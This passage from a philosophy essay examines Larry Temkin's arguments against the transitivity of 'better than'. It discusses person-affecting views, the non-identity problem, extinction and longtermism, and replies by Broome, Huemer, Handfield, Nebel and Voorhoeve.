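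The Wide View cannot explain the reversal, because it ignores people's identities. In this respect the example supports the Narrow View better than another of Temkin's infinite cases, which compares two worlds whose populations triple every day. In the first, each person spends their first day in Hell and the rest of eternity in Heaven, while in the second, each spends their first day in Heaven and the rest of eternity in Hell. Newcomers always outnumber everyone else by two to one, so the first world has more people in Hell than in Heaven every day. Yet it is far better for every person, and Temkin thinks it is clearly the better world. The Wide View implies the same ranking, since it is also based on whole lives, so this case counts only against adding up wellbeing day by day.

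Some of the trouble with O1 and O2 may come from infinity. Suppose there is one person at every whole-number level, positive and negative, and everyone gains one point. Each person is better off, but the list of levels is the same. This cannot happen in a finite population, where a gain for everyone raises the total. So in infinite cases, the principle that an outcome is better if it is better for everyone conflicts with the principle that outcomes with the same levels are equally good, whether or not one accepts the Narrow View.

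In *The Costs of Transitivity* (2015), the Yale moral philosopher Shelly Kagan also finds one example involving infinity "particularly troubling", though most of Temkin's examples do not incline him to deny Transitivity. Temkin uses more than one example involving infinity, so Kagan is not necessarily endorsing the argument from O1 and O2.

### Where the view fails

Temkin concedes that the Narrow View is implausible in the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous. Many choices affect who will be born as well as how well off they will be. Suppose that one energy policy leads to a population at level 40 a century from now, and another leads to an equally large population of entirely different people at level 80. The first policy seems worse, but it harms no one, because the people at level 40 would not exist under the second. The Narrow View therefore implies that neither future population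 is better than the other. The Wide View correctly implies that the population at level 80 is better.

The definition of harm causes another problem. Someone who would live in constant agony, and who does not exist in any other available outcome, could not be better off in an alternative, so creating that person counts as no harm. In the case of O1 and O2, Temkin treats the twenty extra miserable lives as a further reason to prefer O2, but that reason does not follow from the two clauses as he states them. He accepts that the view needs qualifications and a narrower scope. An obvious qualification would be to count a life not worth living as a harm even if the person would otherwise not exist.

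Harney (2023), in *The Interpersonal Comparative View of Welfare*, lists Johann Frick among the contemporary defenders of a person-affecting restriction. Jacob Ross (2015), in *Rethinking the person-affecting principle*, begins from the idea that one outcome can be better than another only if someone fares better in it. He argues that all of Temkin's formulations face serious difficulties, and proposes a replacement in the same spirit that he argues one can accept without giving up Transitivity. If that is right, the appeal of person-affecting ideas does not by itself count against Transitivity.

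Alastair Norcross, a defender of consequentialism, had raised a more targeted objection in 1999. Temkin's 1987 argument relied on the principle that one outcome is worse than another only if it affects people for the worse. Norcross found this plausible in general, but argued that it fails in exactly the cases where Temkin needs it. Temkin replied that the objection left his claims mostly intact, and restated the Essentially Comparative View. Since Temkin accepts that the principle has exceptions, the dispute is about where they fall. Norcross needs a reason other than saving Transitivity to place them in Parfit's paradox. The non-identity problem does not supply one, because the first million people exist in A, A+ and B.

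In some cases, it is also unclear who is who. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley uses Parfit's thought experiments about fission, in which one person divides into two, to argue that person-affecting views face a dilemma. Their treatment of such cases either brings back the problems of impersonal views or makes the views not very person-affecting.

### Horta's alternative

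Oscar Horta accepts that the Narrow View is incompatible with both Transitivity and the Internal Aspects View, but *In Defense of the Internal Aspects View* (Horta 2014) argues that other principles can accommodate the same intuitions. These principles keep the two clauses but give priority to a different group of people: those who exist in the actual world, those who will exist in whichever outcome comes first, or those whose identity is already determined.

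These principles seem to threaten more than Transitivity, because A may be better than A+ if A is actual, while A+ is better than A if A+ is actual. Horta thinks the conflict is only apparent. If being actual is an internal feature of an outcome, then A when it is actual and A when it is merely possible are different outcomes, and no outcome is both better and worse than another. If being actual is not an internal feature, then the principles rank outcomes together with their circumstances, and so imply nothing about how the outcomes themselves compare. Horta concludes that Transitivity and the Internal Aspects View survive either way.

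In *Reply to Horta*, Temkin (2014) agrees that such principles may bear on what we ought to do without showing which outcome is better. His example has the same structure as outcomes I, IV and V. If group A is the actual population, at level 1000, moving to IV is an improvement and moving to V is not. But if group C had been the actual population, at the same level, the reverse would be true. We therefore cannot conclude that IV is better than V in itself. Temkin adds that we would expect this if Horta's principles are essentially comparative.

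Temkin seems right about this, because Horta's principles keep the clause about harm. Suppose group A is actual. If I and IV are the only options, IV does not harm group C. If V is also an option, IV harms each member of group C by 300 points. The actual population is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the alternatives. Horta could also include these in the description of each outcome. Voorhoeve takes this approach to the spectrum argument, letting the goodness of an outcome depend on the feasible set while keeping Transitivity.

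Others apply the person-affecting idea directly to action. In the version Pummer (2024) describes in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, the reasons to do something depend wholly on what would count for or against it from the points of view of particular individuals. Such reasons could change with the available options even if "better than" is transitive. But Arrhenius shows that the population paradoxes reappear as conflicts between judgments about which acts are right, and that deriving them does not require Transitivity. Anyone who applies the idea to action must therefore still reject some attractive judgment. The Narrow View already rejects one when A, A+ and B are all available, because it ranks A+ below A even though A+ is better for everyone in A and the added people have good lives.

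### Extinction and the long-term future

The Narrow View can rank human extinction above survival. Suppose the present generation can either live at level 100 and leave a habitable planet to a million happy generations, or use up the planet's resources, live at level 101, and be the last. The later people would not exist if the present generation used everything up, so their happiness doesn't count on the Narrow View, and extinction ranks higher. A catastrophe that cut short the lives of present people would still be bad, but the view gives no reason to create future people for their own sake. This is typical of person-affecting views, which, as Thornley notes, generally imply that we are never required to create extra people, or to make their existence more likely, if all else is equal.

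Temkin does not accept this as a verdict on extinction, because the Narrow View is only one of several ideals that he thinks matter. He imagines learning that our civilisation and three others, in distant galaxies, will all last for the same thousand years, with only empty space beyond them. This does not bother him, and he would not want us to make significant sacrifices to keep those remote regions habitable. He then imagines that the four civilisations will exist one after another and that the universe will be permanently empty after the fourth, which bothers him a great deal. If events were about to make the universe uninhabitable from then on, he thinks we should make significant sacrifices to prevent it, even if our own civilisation would end after a thousand years regardless.

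Temkin admits that this difference between space and time may be indefensible. If it is right, there is a strong reason to avoid extinction, because it matters that many periods of time contain flourishing lives. This reason does not depend on benefiting any particular person. It also differs from a reason to maximise total wellbeing, since four civilisations can contain the same amount of wellbeing whether they exist together or in succession.

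These questions bear on longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be one of our main moral priorities. In *Incommensurability and intransitivity in longtermism* (2025), Ben Yeoh objects that much longtermist reasoning places all possible futures on a single transitive scale and then maximises expected value. He draws on Temkin and on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Yeoh would keep longtermism but reframe it, with moral limits on what we may do for the sake of the future, a guaranteed minimum of effort for present needs, and some investment in preventing unlikely disasters. He gives Temkin's strong claim about Transitivity a 20% chance of being correct, but calls his percentages heuristic estimates.

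Failures of Transitivity would make it harder to rank many possible futures at once, but they would not show that the far future matters less. One of Yeoh's illustrations compares a benefit counted in the millions with a one-in-a-million chance of a benefit counted in the trillions. A choice between two options cannot contain a betterness cycle, so Transitivity does not settle it. The Narrow View is more relevant, because it implies that if the trillions represent happy people who would otherwise never exist, their happiness adds nothing to the case for taking the chance, whereas the wellbeing of people who will exist whatever we do counts in full.

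## Whether giving up transitivity is coherent

Some critics argue that "better than" is transitive by definition, so no example could count against Transitivity, and anyone who accepts a betterness cycle is misusing the term. Others grant that a cycle is conceivable but argue that believing in one leads to foolish choices or further contradictions.

### The meaning of "better"

Broome (1993), in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, calls the transitivity of betterness "a fact of logic". He argues that for any property F, the relation "is Fer than" must be transitive. If one river is wider than a second, and the second is wider than a third, we can conclude without measuring them that the first is wider than the third. Broome thinks "better than" works the same way because it is the comparative of "good". He also takes this position in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and *Weighing Lives* (2004).

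Huemer reaches the same conclusion from the premises that "x is better than y" means that x has a higher degree of goodness than y, and that a thing's degree of goodness is a property of that thing alone. Transitivity then follows, as it does from the fixed scores of the Internal Aspects View. Broome could not argue this way, because he thinks goodness reduces to betterness. On his account, it is good that you remembered the corkscrew if forgetting it would have been worse. Degrees of goodness then come from the betterness ranking, so they cannot explain why that ranking is transitive.

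Temkin grants that people can use "better" in a way that makes Transitivity true by definition. But he thinks the word has another common sense, which he calls "reason-involving" and considers more important. In this sense, A is better than B if someone who impartially considered every factor relevant to comparing them would have most reason to find A more desirable. Whether this relation is transitive depends on which factors matter in which comparisons, and we cannot determine that from the meaning of a word. Huemer replies that when he reflects on his own concept of goodness, he does not find that it works as Temkin describes.

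Temkin's definition contains another comparative, "more desirable than", which Broome would also consider transitive. If Broome is right about that phrase, a cycle in Temkin's sense would mean that we have most reason to make several rankings that cannot all be true, which would be uncomfortable but not a contradiction.

The relevant factors can change from one comparison to the next without producing a cycle. Bosco (2020), in *Defending the transitivity of "better than" in the face of axiological relativity*, imagines people who want to compare the volumes of various objects but have no formula for volume. They compare the base edges of two prisms if the prisms have the same height and square bases, weigh two objects if they are made of the same material, and see which of two objects displaces more water if both are waterproof. The test varies from pair to pair, but "has a greater volume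 than" is still transitive, because every test tracks the same quantity.

The dispute therefore depends on whether our reasons for preferring some outcomes to others also track a single quantity. Huemer assumes they do, and Temkin thinks they may not. If Broome and Huemer are right about what "better than" means, Temkin should not use that term for his relation. But someone who accepts every judgment in the spectrum argument has the same problem whatever we call the relation.

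### Money pumps and free choices

Suppose that A is better than B and B is better than C, but that C is better than A. You have A, and someone offers to swap it for C if you pay a pound. C is better, so you accept. For the same reason, you then pay a pound to swap C for B, and another to swap B for A. You now have A again and are three pounds poorer. Huemer thinks the best explanation is that at least one of the three judgments was wrong.

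Temkin replies that this "money pump" shows only that it can be irrational to keep such preferences while repeatedly acting on them. People who do not want to go broke can refuse to trade. The trader in the example always takes the best option available at that moment. Temkin rejects this as a general rule of rational choice because it would rule out short-term sacrifices for long-term gains. Voorhoeve, who defends Transitivity, is sympathetic to Temkin's reply.

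Handfield (2014), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, argues that the reply does not address a deeper problem. He describes a series of twelve bad experiences that starts with a month of excruciating torture, passes through food poisoning, flu and migraine, and ends with a mosquito bite that lasts for many years. Each is milder and longer than the one before. Suppose they form a betterness cycle and someone must choose one, with no trading and no money at stake, so that not wanting to go broke cannot guide the choice. Every option is worse than some other, so a person who looks for an option that no other beats will not find one. They may conclude that any choice is as rational as any other, pick at random, and end up with the torture.

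This is a stronger objection than the money pump. Defenders of cycles could add a rule for choosing within a cycle. Carlson has proposed one, but he concedes that the option it selects depends on where one starts counting.

Handfield prefers to say that some neighbouring experiences in the series are incommensurate, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. He imagines someone who makes most of the swaps Temkin would expect but hesitates at two points, one of them between flu and a longer migraine, and there keeps whatever they already have, even if offered a small bonus to swap. Two such gaps are necessary because, with only one, Transitivity and the remaining comparisons in the series would still imply a ranking of the two experiences on either side of it. With two gaps, Transitivity holds, two options are not worse than any other, and the torture is not one of them.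 But Handfield must deny that every experience in the series is better than the next.

### Huemer's dominance argument

Huemer also argues that cycles lead to a contradiction when we combine several pains. E1 is a year of the worst torture imaginable. Each later pain is slightly milder than the one before but lasts twice as long, and E100 is 2⁹⁹ years of barely noticeable discomfort. A defender of cycles thinks that each pain is worse than the one before it, but that E1 is worse than E100.

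Now compare all the odd-numbered pains together with all the even-numbered pains together.

| Starting collection | Replacements | Effect of each replacement | Collection that comes out worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | E1 by E2, E3 by E4, ..., E99 by E100 | Worse | Even |
| Even | E100 by E1, E2 by E3, ..., E98 by E99 | Worse | Odd |

One argument against cycles of "better than" describes two collections that each come out worse than the other, which is impossible. The argument relies on a dominance principle: if we can turn one collection into another by replacing every item with something worse, the second collection is worse. A defender of cycles must reject this principle, because even a cycle of three conflicts with it. Suppose A is better than B and B better than C, but C is better than A. If we take a collection of all three and replace A with B, B with C, and C with A, every replacement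 is for the worse, but we end up with the collection we started with.

We have some independent reason to doubt the principle. In another of Temkin's cases, we can give one person 1,000 days of pain or give 1,010 people one day each. Spreading the pain seems better, even though it adds ten days. But if we face this choice 1,000 times, with a different person at risk of the long pain each time, and always spread it, all 1,010 people suffer for 1,000 days. If we had never spread it, only 1,000 people would have. So a series of choices that each seem better can produce a worse result. This happens because one day of pain does little damage to a life, while a thousand days do a great deal.

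Huemer's argument does not depend on the pains interacting in this way. Suppose that fifty people suffer one pain each, and that in the odd outcome these are E1, E3, and so on up to E99. Each person would be worse off if they instead suffered E2, E4, and so on up to E100, in that order. Each would be better off than in the odd outcome if they suffered E100, E2, E4, and so on up to E98, in that order. These two even outcomes differ only in who suffers which pain, so they seem equally good, yet the first is worse than the odd outcome and the second is better.

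Someone who holds the Essentially Comparative View can accept this result, because the view already allows equally good outcomes to compare differently with a third, as in the planets example. But this answer doesn't work for Huemer's original version, which has only one even-numbered collection. There, they must reject the dominance principle, which seems nearly as obvious as Transitivity. Huemer's argument thus makes cycles harder to accept, though it gives no reason to think the judgments about neighbouring pains are false.

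### Good and bad experiences together

Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, combines pleasures and pains to derive a result that he considers even harder to accept than a cycle. He describes a series of 26 lives, A to Z, which are neutral apart from these experiences:

| Life | Pleasure | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| A | mild, about 100 million years | agony, 1 year |
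| B | slightly more intense, about 50 million years | slightly milder, 2 years |
| ... | ... | ... |
| Z | ecstasy, 3 years | mild, about 34 million years |

At each step from life A to life Z, the pleasure becomes slightly more intense but lasts half as long, while the pain becomes slightly milder but lasts twice as long. The spectrum argument's reasoning implies that each life is worse than the one before. But Z seems better than A, and people who think that no amount of mild pain is as bad as agony should also think that A is a bad life and Z a good one.

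If A is not good and Z is good, the series must contain a first good life. The life just before it is better than it but not good. This violates what Nebel calls the goodness principle, that anything better than a good thing is also good. Nebel derives this violation without using Transitivity. A defender of cycles must therefore reject the goodness principle or deny that any of these lives is good or bad, and Nebel thinks denying that would commit them to saying that nothing is good or bad.

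Temkin gives a reason to doubt such principles. He imagines a series of heads, each with many more hairs than the one before but distributed slightly less evenly. Each head seems hairier than the previous one, yet the final head has a bald spot six inches wide and is not hairy at all. Nebel finds this unconvincing, because if the number of hairs matters for whether one head is hairier than another, it should also matter for whether a head is hairy.

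Nebel also applies the argument to Temkin's reason-involving sense of "better". If the goodness principle fails in that sense, we could have most reason to want x, and most reason to prefer y to x, but not have most reason to want y. Nebel doubts that anyone could even have this combination of attitudes. This version is a more serious problem for Temkin than the argument from meaning, because it uses the sense of "better" that he chose.

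If Broome is right that "good" means "better than some standard", the objection is less independent of Transitivity. The goodness principle then becomes the claim that if x is better than the standard, and y is better than x, then y is better than the standard. This is a case of Transitivity, so someone who already doubts Transitivity has the same reason to doubt the principle. Nebel considers a standard of this kind, an outcome with no sentient beings, and still finds the principle compelling. His argument makes the problem with accepting a cycle more vivid, but it adds a new problem only if goodness is something more than betterness.

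Nebel's series is also a problem for the idea that some neighbours are incommensurate. He thinks that if two things are comparable and only one is bad, the bad one is worse. Suppose that A is bad and that B is either worse than A or on a par with it. Then B must be bad too, since otherwise it would be better than A. Repeating this reasoning implies that Z is bad. Handfield could answer that some neighbours are not comparable at all, but this is hard to believe of two such similar lives. Nebel tentatively blames the vagueness of "bad" and "worse". If he is right, it is false that every life in the series is worse than the one before, even if we cannot identify the step where this fails.

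### Describing outcomes in more detail

These objections don't apply to someone who thinks value depends on the alternatives but denies that this produces cycles. Voorhoeve defends such a position with a choice between three groups. We can save one young person from a terminal illness, 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or several billion from a very slight one. On the view he considers, a person's claim to help is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim, and we should satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims, giving stronger claims more weight.

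Suppose a considerable impairment is serious enough to be weighed against death, and a very slight impairment is serious enough to be weighed against a considerable one but not against death.

| Groups we can help | Claims about the very slight impairment | Whom to help |
|---|---|---|
| Death, considerable | – | Considerable |
| Considerable, very slight | Relevant | Very slight |
| Death, very slight | Irrelevant | Death |
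| All three | Irrelevant | Considerable |

The first three rows look like a cycle. But Voorhoeve argues that if the relevance of a claim is a reason for choosing, it belongs in the description of the outcome. Saving billions from a very slight impairment when their claims are relevant is then a different outcome from saving them when their claims are irrelevant. The ranking, from best to worst, is:

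1. very slight impairment, relevant claims
2. considerable impairment
3. death
4. very slight impairment, irrelevant claims

This ranking is transitive, and it yields all four choices. Voorhoeve adds that the choices might not be based on which outcome is better. The philosopher Frances Kamm suggests that helping the billions instead would be disrespectful to the dying person, which could be a reason to save that person even if doing so did not make the outcome better.

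In *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, Handfield keeps the outcomes as they are and instead makes "better than" relative to a feasible set, the set of outcomes that could come about in a given choice. Transitivity then has to hold only within each set. Each of the three judgments in Parfit's paradox compares two outcomes as the only options, so the judgments concern three different sets and do not conflict with Transitivity in Handfield's sense.

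Handfield also shows that a cycle can arise without any dependence on other alternatives. He invents a relation, "more ertnog than". If two things differ in height by two inches or more, the taller is more ertnog. Otherwise, the heavier is. Take three people:

| Person | Height (inches) | Weight (pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 180 |
| B | 71 | 170 |
| C | 72 | 160 |

Suppose the taller of two people is "more ertnog", unless their heights are too close to count, in which case the heavier one is. A is more ertnog than B, and B is more ertnog than C, because of their weight. But C is more ertnog than A, because C is two inches taller. Each comparison depends only on the height and weight of the two people. So there can be a cycle even if the ranking of any two outcomes depends only on their internal features. There also need not be a cycle if the ranking depends on the feasible set. This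 weakens the link Temkin draws between comparative value and the failure of Transitivity, but it does not show that "better than" is transitive. The spectrum argument might work in the same way, with duration deciding between neighbouring pains and intensity deciding between the two ends.

Making betterness relative to the set of available options removes a cycle only if our judgments change when more options become available. If all hundred of Huemer's pains are available, and each still seems better than the next while the last seems better than the first, the cycle lies within a single set. Handfield says that Temkin offers no argument for such a cycle. Voorhoeve's view of relevant claims rules one out in cases that involve many people, but for a single life his defence is that we should not trust the judgments.

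Muñoz (2022), in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, describes a related failure within one set of options. The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that saving more people is not in itself better than saving fewer different people. Suppose that a drug could save Aaron, Alex and Alice, who need a third of it each, or Betty and Boris, who need half each. We could also waste some of it and save fewer people. On Taurek's view, saving Betty alone is as good as saving Aaron alone, and also as good as saving both Aaron and Alex. But saving Aaron and Alex is better than saving only Aaron. Other philosophers had tried to avoid such results by counting a needless death as a special defect, but that does not help here because all three options involve one.

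If the options that Taurek refuses to rank are equally good, "at least as good as" is not transitive, but if they are incommensurate, they don't violate transitivity. This supports Handfield's view that incommensurability is the smaller concession. Many philosophers already accept that some values are incommensurate, but hardly any accept cycles.

### Comparisons across choices

Temkin replies that if outcomes are described finely, Transitivity "fails to apply" where we expected it to. He calls a relation nontransitive if Transitivity is either false of it or does not apply to the alternatives in question. He thinks Transitivity may be so important in practice because it lets us find the best option by comparing two at a time, as the car buyer did, with each option staying the same throughout. In Voorhoeve's example, someone who compares only the considerable and very slight impairments will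 rule out helping the 10,000 people. If it then turns out that we could also save the dying person, we should help the 10,000.

Voorhoeve thinks Transitivity does apply. In his view, it makes sense to say that saving the billions is better when their claims are relevant than when they are not, even though the two outcomes can never be options in the same choice. He also thinks Temkin exaggerates the inconvenience. Suppose we can help only one of the groups in a long series that runs from a terminal illness to a headache, and only the claims of the first nine groups are relevant when death is at stake. Then it is better to help the ninth group than the eighth, the eighth than the seventh, and so on down to the first, and better to help the first than any group after the ninth. Once we know all the options, we can still find the best one by comparing two at a time.

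Voorhoeve thinks the main point of Transitivity is to avoid dead ends, choices in which every option is worse than another. Handfield agrees, and warns that Temkin's demand for comparisons across choices threatens asymmetry as well as Transitivity. Asymmetry, which we normally assume, means that if one option is better than another, the second is not better than the first. Suppose that A, A+ and B are all available. If A is the best of the three, it is better than A+, although A+ was better when those two were the only options. If B is the best, it is better than A, although A was better when those two were the only options.

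The Narrow Person-Affecting View produces the first of these reversals, as the calculation of shortfalls showed. Voorhoeve's example contains one too, since helping the billions is better than helping the 10,000 only when nobody is dying. If these reversals show that betterness is not asymmetric, the idea of a better outcome hardly makes sense. But they may show only that which outcome is better depends on the available options, and in that case the same explanation can be given for the apparent failures of Transitivity.

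Temkin is right that on either proposal we lose the ability to work out once which of two outcomes is better and rely on the answer in every later choice. But this is a failure of the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, which a view on which value depends on the whole feasible set has to give up anyway. The dead ends arise only if there is a cycle among the options in a single choice, and to get such a cycle Temkin needs judgments that stay the same when every option in the series is available.
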